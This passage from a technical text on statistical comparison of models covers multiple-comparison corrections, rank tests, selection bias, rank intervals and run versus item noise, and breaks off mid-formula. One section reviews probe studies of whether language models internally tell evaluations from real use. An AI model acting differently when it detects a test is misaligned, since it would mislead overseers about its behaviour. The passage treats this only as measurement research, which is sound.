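Correction reduces power. A test that would detect a given difference 80% of the time without correction detects it about 50% of the time under Bonferroni with five models, and 24% of the time with 15. Restoring the power takes more items, but the number needed grows slowly with the number of comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of items by about 2.1. For 105 comparisons the factor is about 2.4, which raises the earlier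 figure of 600 items per class for separating AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92 to about 1,400.

The ranking by Cai and colleagues has too few items to separate the closest models. If the AUCs of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.7, Hanley and McNeil's formula would find none of the 14 gaps between neighbouring models significant for new items, even without correction. With a correlation of 0.9, four would be significant individually, but none would meet the Bonferroni threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 is clearly better than DeepSeek-V3.1, but its lead of 0.010 over Claude Sonnet 4.6 could easily come from the choice of responses.

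Correction can also make real differences non-significant when the models are close. Mandujano Reyes compared six models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. In a second, equally defensible analysis, one of those three narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

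For the sign test, correction also raises the minimum number of datasets. The smallest p-value from $n$ datasets is $2^{1-n}$, so the Bonferroni threshold sets the following limits:

| Models | Pairs | Bonferroni threshold | Datasets needed if one model wins on all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.00048 | 13 |

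The signed-rank test has the same limits. So does Holm's correction, because its first step uses the Bonferroni threshold. On Hu's seven safety benchmarks, an evaluator could compare at most three models in this way.

In the running example, the t-test on five runs gave $p$ = 0.041 for models A and B. If the evaluator also compares both with a model C, Bonferroni lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and the difference between A and B is no longer significant. Under Holm, it remains significant only if the smaller of the other two p-values is at most 0.017 and the larger is at most 0.025.

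### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

Demšar recommends first using the Friedman test to check whether several models differ at all across several datasets, and then using the Nemenyi test to find which pairs differ.

The evaluator ranks the $k$ models on each of $N$ datasets, with 1 for the best and average ranks for ties, then computes each model's average rank $R_j$. If the models are equally good, all the average ranks should be close to $(k+1)/2$. The Friedman statistic measures how far they spread:

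$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

With enough datasets, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. If the result is significant, the Nemenyi test declares two models different when their average ranks differ by at least the *critical difference*,

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

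where $q$ depends on the number of models and the significance level.

García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, applied this to the accuracy of five classifiers on 30 datasets. The average ranks were 2.10 for the C4.5 decision tree, 2.20 for naive Bayes, 3.12 for the rule learner CN2, 3.25 for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 4.33 for a kernel method. The Friedman statistic was 39.6, far above the critical value of 9.5. For five models, $q$ is 2.73 at the 0.05 level, so the critical difference is about 1.11, and four of the ten pairs differ in average rank by more than that.

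García and Herrera advise against Nemenyi's test because it applies the same strict threshold to every pair. Holm's procedure found five differences in the same data. Shaffer's procedure found six and the Bergmann–Hommel procedure found eight, by using the logical links between hypotheses. If A and B differ, for example, C cannot be equal to both. Once one pair of five models differs, at most six of the ten null hypotheses can be true, so Shaffer's procedure uses a threshold of 0.05/6 at the second step, where Holm's uses 0.05/9. The Bergmann–Hommel procedure checks every combination of hypotheses that could be true together. This takes a lot of computation with many models, and García and Herrera recommend Shaffer's procedure for most purposes.

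### When other models decide the result

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to comparing models by average rank, whichever correction for multiple comparisons is used. Two models' average ranks depend on the other models in the comparison, so adding or removing a third model can change whether the two differ significantly.

In their first example, A has an accuracy of 50% on ten datasets and 80% on another ten, while B has the reverse. Each wins ten times by the same margin, so a sign test gives $p$ = 1. They then add three models. On the first ten datasets, all three score between A and B. On the other ten, two score higher than both A and B, and one scores lower. B's average rank is now 1.5 places better than A's, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, although the accuracies of A and B haven't changed.

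Including other models can also hide a difference between A and B. Suppose B usually beats A, but three other models nearly always beat both. The average ranks of A and B can then differ by hardly more than 1, so with 20 datasets and a critical difference of 1.4, the average-rank test would not find a significant difference even if B beat A on all 20. In their simulation of such a case without any correction, the sign test detected the difference 94% of the time and the average-rank test about 5%.

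This also happens with real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes on 54 datasets, each time including two of five other classifiers. The difference between the two versions was significant for seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers. A researcher could exploit this by adding weaker variants of a new method to the comparison. On datasets where the new method beats an older one, the variants also rank above the older method and lower its rank further.

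Their alternative is to compare each pair with a signed-rank test or a sign test, then apply a correction such as Holm. The signed-rank p-value for the two versions of naive Bayes was 0.0002, regardless of which other classifiers were in the pool. This approach is better when there are enough datasets. With seven benchmarks and five models, however, no pairwise result can be significant after correction. The Friedman test can still show that some of the models differ, but the evaluator should not say which pairs do.

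### Choosing the best layer, prompt or run

Corrections work only if the evaluator counts all the tests. Someone who tries 30 versions of a detector, keeps the best and tests it once has implicitly made 30 comparisons. Suppose every version gives random scores to 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. If the versions are independent, the best AUC is on average:

| Versions tried | Average AUC of the best |
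|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.60 |

Probes are especially prone to this problem, because a researcher can fit one to each of a model's dozens of layers. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used probes to study whether models internally distinguish tests from real use. At each layer, they took the difference between a model's average activations on test-like and deployment-like prompts. They then scored prompts from another dataset by how far their activations pointed in that direction.

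The reported AUC of each model's best layer ranges from 0.60 to 0.86 across 36 model variants, with a mean of 0.73. The models' averages over all layers range only from 0.46 to 0.66, with an overall mean of 0.53. Each best layer was chosen on the same items used to report its AUC, so the higher figures are partly a result of selection. When the search for the best layer was repeated on a second dataset for ten Gemma models, the new best layer was within three layers of the original in four models, but at least 20 layers away in another four. In the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3, it moved from layer 46 to layer 2.

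A random score is also too lenient a baseline for a probe. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 on 120 items for its best layer and compares it with ten random directions at the same layer. The random directions' AUCs averaged 0.48, and their standard deviation of 0.10 was about twice what random scores would give. Prompts of the same class often share features such as length and format, so even an arbitrary direction can partly separate the classes. If that spread is typical, the best of 30 independent random directions would have an AUC of about 0.7. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effect, but an AUC of 0.73 for the best layer is still weak evidence.

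Nayan and colleagues have stronger evidence from another experiment, in which a probe trained directly on the second kind of prompt kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of prompts it had not seen. The models therefore probably encode something that separates these prompts, even if the best-layer AUCs exaggerate how well the original directions detect it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) also reports the highest AUC over layers, along with the depth at which it occurs. That depth is unreliable too if the peak is partly due to chance.

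The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of items and test it on another that played no part in the choice. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) selects the layer with the highest AUC on validation data, but considers only layers already significant on the test set. This compromises the result on that test set, though not the results on the two other datasets. An evaluator with too few items to split can use a permutation test that includes the selection. For each permutation, the evaluator shuffles the labels, recomputes every layer's AUC and records the highest, then compares the real maximum with the shuffled maximums.

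Researchers have the same freedom when they choose prompts. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of "true" as a confidence score. For a small Qwen model on questions about common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.548 with one wording and 0.620 with another, while a baseline that needed no second question had 0.611. Phalod reported both wordings, but someone who reported only one could have claimed that the method did worse than the baseline or that it did slightly better.

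Choosing which run to report is the crudest form of selection. In the running example, an evaluator who published only run 3 would report a lead of 0.015 for model A, although its average lead over the five runs is 0.0086.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A corrected set of comparisons can also show how uncertain each model's rank is. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains how to find a model's rank interval, the range of places it could hold, by counting the models that are significantly better or worse. If two models are significantly better than model A and four are significantly worse, A's interval runs from third place to fifth from last.

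The five classifiers in García and Herrera's example have the following intervals:

| Classifier | Average rank | Rank interval from Holm | Rank interval from Bergmann–Hommel |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 2.10 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.20 | 1–4 | 1–2 |
| CN2 | 3.12 | 1–4 | 3–4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 3.25 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| Kernel method | 4.33 | 5 | 5 |

If the correction controls the family-wise error rate at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals are correct. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes this *simultaneous* coverage from *marginal* coverage, where each interval separately has a 95% chance of being correct. A marginal interval for one model requires a correction only for that model's $k-1$ comparisons with the others, so it is usually narrower. It is suitable if the evaluator chose the model in advance, for example because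 they were considering deploying it, but not if they chose it because it came first.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not give simultaneous intervals. In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues compared the AUCs of 37 models at recognizing test transcripts, and 381 of the 666 pairs remained significant after this correction. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about 19 of those differences could be false. That error rate is acceptable for describing the overall pattern, but a single false difference is enough to make a rank interval wrong. Nayan and colleagues warn against reading much into the order of the top models.

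### Leaderboards under repeated inspection

People check leaderboards repeatedly as new results arrive, which is another source of multiple comparisons. If two models are equally good and an evaluator tests them at the 0.05 level after each of 20 equal batches of data, at least one test will be significant about 25% of the time. Holm's procedure, which corrects for the number of model pairs, does not correct for this repeated testing.

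*Anytime-valid* methods limit the false positive rate however often the evaluator checks the results. One approach uses an *e-process*, which resembles the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler doesn't gain on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every run and reject the hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

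Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine this with a version of Holm's procedure in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. With ten models, there are 90 directional claims of the form "A is better than B". A claim needs a wealth of 1,800 (20 × 90) if there is no evidence for any of the others, and this threshold falls as evidence for the others accumulates. In their simulations, uncorrected comparisons and Holm-corrected t-tests both exceeded the 5% error target when results were checked repeatedly, while their method stayed below it.

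They also ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Nine of the single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs, always because of three closely matched models. Their method resolved 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs and left those three models unresolved. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops rank intervals with the same kind of guarantee and applies them to up to 395 models.

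The guarantee of Gao and colleagues covers only the fixed set of items, so it accounts for run noise but not item noise. Their method is also designed for average scores, and it is fast largely because it treats items or groups of items as separate evidence. AUC is not an average of item scores, so an evaluator would have to use the slower version, which takes one number from each run. With a true gap of 0.0086 and the run noise of the running example, their formula gives about 700 runs to reach a wealth of 20, even with the best choice of stake. The t-test needed only five runs, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed and that the evaluator looks at the results only once. For AUC, it is usually more practical to fix the number of runs in advance and test once.

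### The case against correcting

Leaving exploratory results uncorrected can be reasonable. An evaluator who screens dozens of prompts or layers for promising candidates loses little by following up a false lead, but may never return to a good idea discarded after a strict correction. The size of the family of tests is also partly arbitrary. Evaluators don't correct for every test they run in their careers, and it seems odd that the evidence for a difference between A and B should weaken because the evaluator also tested C.

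But this works only if a second stage follows. The largest gaps in a screening are the most likely to be partly due to luck, and readers often take an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Someone who doesn't correct should at least report how many comparisons they made and test the promising ones again on new items. If no second stage is possible, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a reasonable compromise, because it allows some false findings but limits their share.

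Researchers can also separate the two kinds of work within one study. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) names ten primary comparisons in advance and corrects them as a family with the Holm method, but reports uncorrected confidence intervals for the secondary comparisons. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects the 16 tests behind its main claims as one family and 24 robustness checks as another. It also warns that losing significance after correction is not evidence of equality.

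## Re-analyses of published comparisons

Researchers sometimes publish enough detail for others to apply a different test to the same scores. This can show that a conclusion does not follow from its data, but it rarely shows which model is better because it adds no new observations. Two well-documented cases come from drug discovery and civil war forecasting. In both, the researchers trained their own classifiers, so conclusions about language models may fail re-analysis more or less often, but AUC works the same way.

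### Neural networks and support vector machines on 1,310 assays

Mayr and colleagues (2018) compared methods of predicting whether a chemical compound is active in an assay, a laboratory test of, for example, whether the compound blocks a certain protein. They treated 1,310 assays as separate datasets and used threefold cross-validation on each. Neural networks did better than support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, with a p-value of about 0.0000002 in a signed-rank test. Mayr and colleagues concluded that deep learning significantly outperformed all competing methods.

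In *Validating the validation*, Robinson, Glen and Lee (2020) applied a sign test to the same scores. The 95% interval for the networks' win rate was 50.1% to 56.4% of assays, so the result was only just significant. The support vector machines won on 62.5% of the assays with more than 1,000 compounds in the test set.

Robinson and colleagues also give a narrower interval, 50.2% to 53.4%, which they get by treating all 3,930 folds as independent observations. Counting by assay is safer because the three folds of an assay share training compounds and concern the same biological question.

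To explain why the signed-rank test can mislead here, they compare two assays:

| Assay and fold | Active / inactive compounds | Neural network AUC (95% interval) | Support vector machine AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fold 1 | 32 / 3 | 0.44 (0.035–0.94) | 0.38 (0.02–0.94) |
| A, fold 2 | 29 / 1 | 0.62 (0–1) | 0.97 (0–1) |
| A, fold 3 | 29 / 6 | 0.64 (0.34–0.86) | 0.68 (0.38–0.88) |
| B, fold 1 | 5,553 / 13,855 | 0.889 (0.883–0.895) | 0.926 (0.921–0.931) |
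| B, fold 2 | 6,918 / 18,247 | 0.905 (0.900–0.910) | 0.926 (0.921–0.930) |
| B, fold 3 | 5,491 / 13,872 | 0.906 (0.900–0.911) | 0.934 (0.930–0.939) |

The support vector machine leads by about 0.10 AUC on assay A and 0.029 on assay B, so the signed-rank test gives assay A the higher rank. But the lead on assay A comes from a single compound, the only inactive one in fold 2. The AUC for that fold is the share of its 29 active compounds that score higher than the inactive one. The network placed 18 of them above it, and the support vector machine placed 28. Without that fold, the network would lead by 0.54 to 0.53. On assay B, the support vector machine leads in every fold by several times the noise.

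Robinson and colleagues express this difference as an *effect size*, which divides the gap by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two methods' average AUCs over the folds, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. The effect size is 0.55 on assay A and 4.40 on assay B. But three folds give only a rough estimate of the spread. When Robinson and colleagues simulated threefold cross-validation with 300 training examples, 95% intervals based on the spread between folds contained the true AUC only about 80% of the time.

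Averaging over unequal folds can also distort the result for a single assay. On another small assay, the network had AUCs of 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56. The zero comes from a fold with two active compounds and one inactive, where the AUC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The three AUCs average 0.42, which is worse than chance, although the largest fold, with 18 compounds of each class, gave 0.69.

Small test sets alone do not invalidate the signed-rank p-value. The test assumes only that, if the two methods were interchangeable, each gap would be equally likely to favour either one, and this holds even for very noisy gaps. But the test weights the assays poorly, because the noisiest ones tend to produce the largest gaps and therefore get the highest ranks. Both assays in the table favour the support vector machine, so they show that the weights are poor but not which method benefits.

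Safety datasets also vary in size. Suppose two guard models have AUCs near 0.90, with a correlation of 0.7 between them. A gap of 0.05 on a dataset with 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts is about 1.3 standard errors from zero, while a gap of 0.02 on a dataset with 2,000 of each is about five. The signed-rank test still ranks the first gap higher, because it ranks gaps by magnitude alone. An evaluator could instead report each gap with its own confidence interval, or use a meta-analysis that gives more weight to the more precise gaps.

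### Statistical and practical significance

With 1,310 datasets, a difference can easily be statistically significant without being practically significant, meaning large enough to affect a decision. By the normal approximation for the signed-rank test, one method needs only about 58% of the total rank sum, compared with 50% for an even split, to reach a p-value of 0.0000002.

Mayr and colleagues and Robinson and colleagues disagree mainly about practical significance. Robinson and colleagues write that deep learning does not significantly outperform all its competitors, but their own sign test narrowly rejects the hypothesis that networks and support vector machines perform equally well. More convincingly, they argue that a chemist who always chose the network would have used the lower-scoring method on almost half of the assays. Networks and support vector machines each had the highest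 AUC on about 25% of folds, and every other method came first on at least 5%.

The win rate has its own weaknesses as a measure of practical importance. Noise in small test sets pulls it towards 50%, so the network may truly be better on more than about 53% of the assays. The win rate also does not reflect how much AUC is lost by choosing the worse method, which is little on most of the large assays, where the two methods' AUCs are almost identical.

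If the 62.5% result for large assays refers to the 177 assays whose test sets average more than 1,000 compounds, a sign test on them gives a p-value of about 0.001 in favour of support vector machines. The networks must then have won about 56% of the smaller assays. This pattern needs to be tested on new data, because the cutoff of 1,000 is arbitrary and Robinson and colleagues note that better tuning might change the results.

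For a safety filter, the practical significance of a difference between models depends on the threshold at which the filter will run. If a service receives 10,000 harmful prompts a month, raising the true positive rate by one percentage point at the chosen false positive rate catches 100 more of them. The evaluator can decide in advance how many additional catches would justify switching models.

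### A civil war forecast with 11 positive cases

In the drug-discovery study, a modest difference had a very small p-value. Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis's 2020 study of civil war had the opposite problem, because its model's apparent lead rested on very few positive cases. The model uses theories of how conflicts escalate to forecast where civil wars will begin. Blair and Sambanis reported that it had a higher AUC than several alternatives, but they did not test the differences.

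*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) re-analysed a published comparison of models that predict outbreaks of war. The test data had 15,744 rows but only 11 outbreaks. The escalation model's AUC was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95. One-sided tests comparing it with the four alternatives gave p-values of 0.26, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.25, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

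With 11 positive cases, moving one outbreak from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUC by about 0.09. In the comparison Kapoor and Narayanan treat as most important, the escalation model had an AUC 0.03 higher. The standard error is about 0.07, despite the thousands of peaceful rows.

The lead also depended on how Blair and Sambanis drew the ROC curve. An empirical curve with 11 positive cases rises in at most 11 steps. They instead fitted a smooth curve, which assumes that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution after a suitable transformation. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) found in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* that the escalation model's lead was "entirely conditional" on this smoothing. Several alternatives did better on the empirical curves. Beger and colleagues also found that the original study had implemented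 two alternatives incorrectly and scored some forecasts against ongoing wars instead of new ones.

In their reply, *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* (2021), Blair and Sambanis call the choice of curve a minor technical question and argue that preferring empirical curves is itself subjective. They report that their model matches or outperforms the alternatives on a range of measures. Smoothing is legitimate, and Hanley and McNeil used it for coarse ratings, but with only 11 outbreaks the normality assumption determines much of the curve's shape. If the ranking depends on whether the curve is smoothed, the data are too weak to support either order. Kapoor and Narayanan tested only the smoothed AUCs, but the opposite lead in the empirical AUCs would also be very uncertain because it rests on the same 11 outbreaks.

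Significance tests on published scores cannot detect *leakage*, in which information that would not be available in real use makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 civil war studies that had released their code and data. Four claimed that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, and all four had leakage. In one of the four, by Muchlinski and colleagues, more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and the researchers had filled them in with a procedure that had access to the outcomes. Their random forest had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the best logistic regression. After correction, the random forest had an AUC of 0.64 and the best logistic regression 0.68.

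### How often researchers test their comparisons

Nine of those 12 civil war studies included no significance test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons. Testing is also rare among language model benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, drawn from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that used a test must be lower, because a paper that only reported error bars would also count.

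The figure is a limited guide to current safety evaluations. About 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences. One expert coded most of the papers, and where two coded them independently, their agreement across all the questions was only moderate. The review also covers the papers that introduced benchmarks, and later users of a benchmark may run statistical tests more or less often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that an untested difference is not necessarily noise. A large gap on thousands of items can be real even if nobody calculated a p-value.

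Including a statistical test does not make a comparison reliable if the test is invalid, as it was in nearly all the biomedical studies that Zeng and colleagues examined.

### An audit of a language model ranking

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) re-analyzed his own ranking of eight language models. Each model listed the parts of a prompt, such as rules and conditions, two to five times. The score was the average overlap between two runs' lists, which is the number of entries they share divided by the number that appear in either. This score measures consistency rather than AUC, but Sarkar ranked the models in the usual way, by their average scores over a small set of prompts.

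He then bootstrapped the prompts 10,000 times, scoring every model on the same draw and sorting the table again each time. For prompts he had measured more than once, the original table used the result from the round with the larger time budget. He also recalculated that table using the earliest result instead.

| Model | Prompts | Overlap | Kept its rank when resampled | Overlap under the second rule | Rank under the second rule |
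|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 2. gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% | 0.93 | 2 |
| 3. mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% | 0.80 | 3 |
| 4. ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% | 0.69 | 5 |
| 5. gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% | 0.68 | 6 |
| 6. minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% | 0.70 | 4 |
| 7. qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% | 0.65 | 7 |
| 8. gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% | 0.39 | 8 |

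Only the bottom of the ranking is stable. The last model kept its place in 99% of the draws, while the four in the middle kept theirs in 27% to 48%. These percentages are not the probabilities that the ranks are correct. Two equally consistent models next to each other would often swap places, even if both were clearly better than the rest, so Sarkar considers rank intervals a better method.

Under the second rule, minimax-m2.7 rose from sixth to fourth because two models above it fell, although its score did not change. The study's headline figure, the share of model-prompt combinations in which every run gave an identical list, fell from 27.6% to 20.5%. Both rules are defensible, and Sarkar had not originally recorded which one he used.

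Different models had also completed different prompts. The two MiniMax models scored 0.96 and 0.70 overall, but they had only two prompts in common, and both scored 1 on each. Their gap of 0.26 therefore comes entirely from prompts that only one of them completed. The evidence of a difference between the two gpt-oss models is much stronger. On the 18 prompts that both completed, the smaller model led by 0.38, with a signed-rank p-value of about 0.005.

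Sarkar checked seven claims and assumptions, and only the claim that gpt-oss:120b was the least consistent model remained well supported. This is one small study of an unusual task, so it cannot show how often other rankings would fail the same checks.

The audit was possible because the researcher had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs. Deciding which of the top two models is better would take more prompts, but the company hosting the eight models withdrew both of them and two others within ten weeks of the measurements. Their weights are public, so another researcher could run them elsewhere, but they might behave differently on a different host.

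## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation

A re-analysis of published scores cannot show how often a ranking would change if someone ran the same evaluation again. On fixed items, that depends on only two things: the true gap between the models and the run noise. Suppose model A's long-run AUC is 0.005 higher than model B's, and each model's AUC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the noise is normal and each model gets $R$ runs, the probability that B has the higher average is

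$$P(\text{B leads}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{R}{2}}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The 2 is there because both models contribute noise to the gap.

| Runs of each model | Wrong model leads | Two separate evaluations disagree on the order |
|---|---|---|
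| 1 | 36% | 46% |
| 3 | 27% | 39% |
| 10 | 13% | 23% |
| 30 | 3% | 5% |

If two evaluators each ran both models once, using the same items and settings, they would rank the models in opposite orders almost half the time. An evaluator would have to run each model 22 times to bring the chance of a wrong order below 5%.

Few researchers have published the run noise of an AUC, so it is hard to say how typical 0.01 is. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives figures for probes. Refitting the same small neural network on the same data changed its AUC by about 0.002, because of how a numerical library divides work between processor threads. Starting the fit from different random values produced a spread of 0.003 to 0.014. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.002 instead of 0.01, the wrong model would lead after a single run only 4% of the time.

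Most other experiments of this kind measured accuracy, pass rates or win rates, so their design lessons apply to AUC better than their numerical results do.

### Separating item noise from run noise

For a score that is an average over $N$ items, such as accuracy, the two kinds of noise combine in a simple way. Each item has a long-run average score, which the model would reach over infinitely many runs. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ be the variance of these averages between items, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ the typical variance of one item's score between runs. Then

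$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{N R}$$

Only the second term contains $R$, so no number of runs can reduce the first term, but adding items reduces both. The first term drops out if the claim is only about these items. The formula also applies to the gap between two models if each item's score is replaced by its paired difference.

Item noise and run noise are harder to separate for AUC, because an item's contribution depends on the scores of all the items in the other class, so the evaluator has to resample. The variance of the AUC between runs on the fixed items gives the run noise. Bootstrapping the items, with all $R$ runs kept for each item drawn, gives the item noise plus $1/R$ of the run noise. Subtracting $1/R$ of the run noise leaves the item noise, provided the random variation in one item's score is independent of the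 variation in another's.

In the running example, the assumed standard error of the gap for new items was 0.0175 for a single run, which is a variance of 0.000306. Variance between runs accounted for 0.000042 of this, or about 14%. Averaging over unlimited runs would therefore narrow a confidence interval for new items by only about 7%.

Radiologists have long dealt with the same problem, because several readers usually judge the same images. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* lets the researcher treat the readers, the cases or both as a random sample, depending on what the conclusion should cover. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used an established method that recomputes the AUC with each case left out in turn, then uses the results to separate variability among cases from variability among readers. Each run of a language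 model corresponds to a reader, except that runs of the same model differ only by chance and not in skill.

### What changes between identical runs

The run part of the formula also has $N$ in the denominator, so small benchmarks should be the least repeatable. The results in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, fit this prediction. Its developers ran each model three times on each benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the scores had a standard deviation below one point. The least stable benchmark had 100 questions, and its standard deviations averaged 3.1 points, with a maximum of 4.2.

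Having the model choose its most probable answer reduces variation between runs but does not eliminate it. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores on reasoning tasks still varied in this mode, and *Auditing the Judge* found that only about 47% of such outputs were identical between runs.

A model's scores can also vary between runs when its verdicts stay the same. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Jev judged five times whether chemistry answers met a grading criterion. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, always on answers to which Jev gave an average probability close to 0.5. But between 64% and 96% of the probabilities changed at least slightly, depending on how the question was put. Variation in accuracy between runs is therefore a poor guide to variation in AUC. Accuracy changes only when an item crosses the threshold, whereas AUC can change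 whenever two items from opposite classes with similar probabilities swap order, anywhere on the scale.

### How much repetition can achieve

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of noise in code generation. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website that checks submitted programs automatically. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3, which keeps the randomness of the outputs fairly low. This produced 15,840 attempts, each scored as a pass or a fail.

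GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts under the more detailed prompt. The estimates of Zhou and colleagues for this model are 0.188 for the item part and 0.055 for the run part, and putting them into the formula gives these standard errors:

| Design | Standard error for new problems | Standard error for these problems |
|---|---|---|
| 99 problems, 1 run | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 99 problems, 5 runs | 4.5 points | 1.0 points |
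| 99 problems, unlimited runs | 4.4 points | 0 |
| 198 problems, 1 run | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

If a claim is about new problems, doubling the number of problems helps far more than running each problem five times as often, and it takes fewer than half as many attempts.

Zhou and colleagues call $1 + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ the *variance ceiling*, because it is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the median was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited runs would thus narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The reduction is small because, on average, the models passed about 80% of the problems either every time or never.

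Pooling the 495 attempts per prompt as if they were independent gives a confidence interval of the wrong width, both for new problems and for the ones tested. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval is 8.6 points wide. It should be 18.2 points wide for new problems, because only 99 problems were tested, and 4.1 points wide for these particular problems, because differences in difficulty are not noise when the problems are fixed. Across the models, the pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. In simulations with known answers, pooled 95% intervals contained the true population average only 60% to 72% of the time.

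Twelve of the 15 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, including those among the top three, were not significant under a paired bootstrap that resamples whole problems.

Cost can still justify repetition. If a new problem costs $c_p$ and one attempt costs $c_g$, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

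According to Zhou and colleagues' figures, a second run becomes worth considering when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. Safety prompts that need an expert to write and label them could easily be that expensive. Estimating the run noise also takes at least two or three runs.

### Which kind of noise is larger

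Wang reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. In his measurements, run noise is typically larger than item noise, so averaging over several answers per question can greatly increase power. With about 1,000 sampled answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, the item noise in the gap between two models was usually less than half the run noise. For two models that he trained further from the same starting point and tested on 500 software engineering tasks, the item noise was about a sixth of the run noise. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error of that gap to roughly a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

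Most of the disagreement arises because Zhou and colleagues estimated the noise in one model's score, while Wang estimated the noise in the gap between two models on the same items. Pairing can remove most of the item noise from that gap, but it doesn't reduce the run noise, because the models' random choices are independent and their run variances add.

The data of Zhou and colleagues can be used to check this. GPT-4.1-mini has an item part of 0.203 and a run part of 0.041. In the gap between it and GPT-4.1, the run part is 0.055 + 0.041 = 0.096. The item part is

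$$0.188 + 0.203 - 2r\sqrt{0.188 \times 0.203}$$

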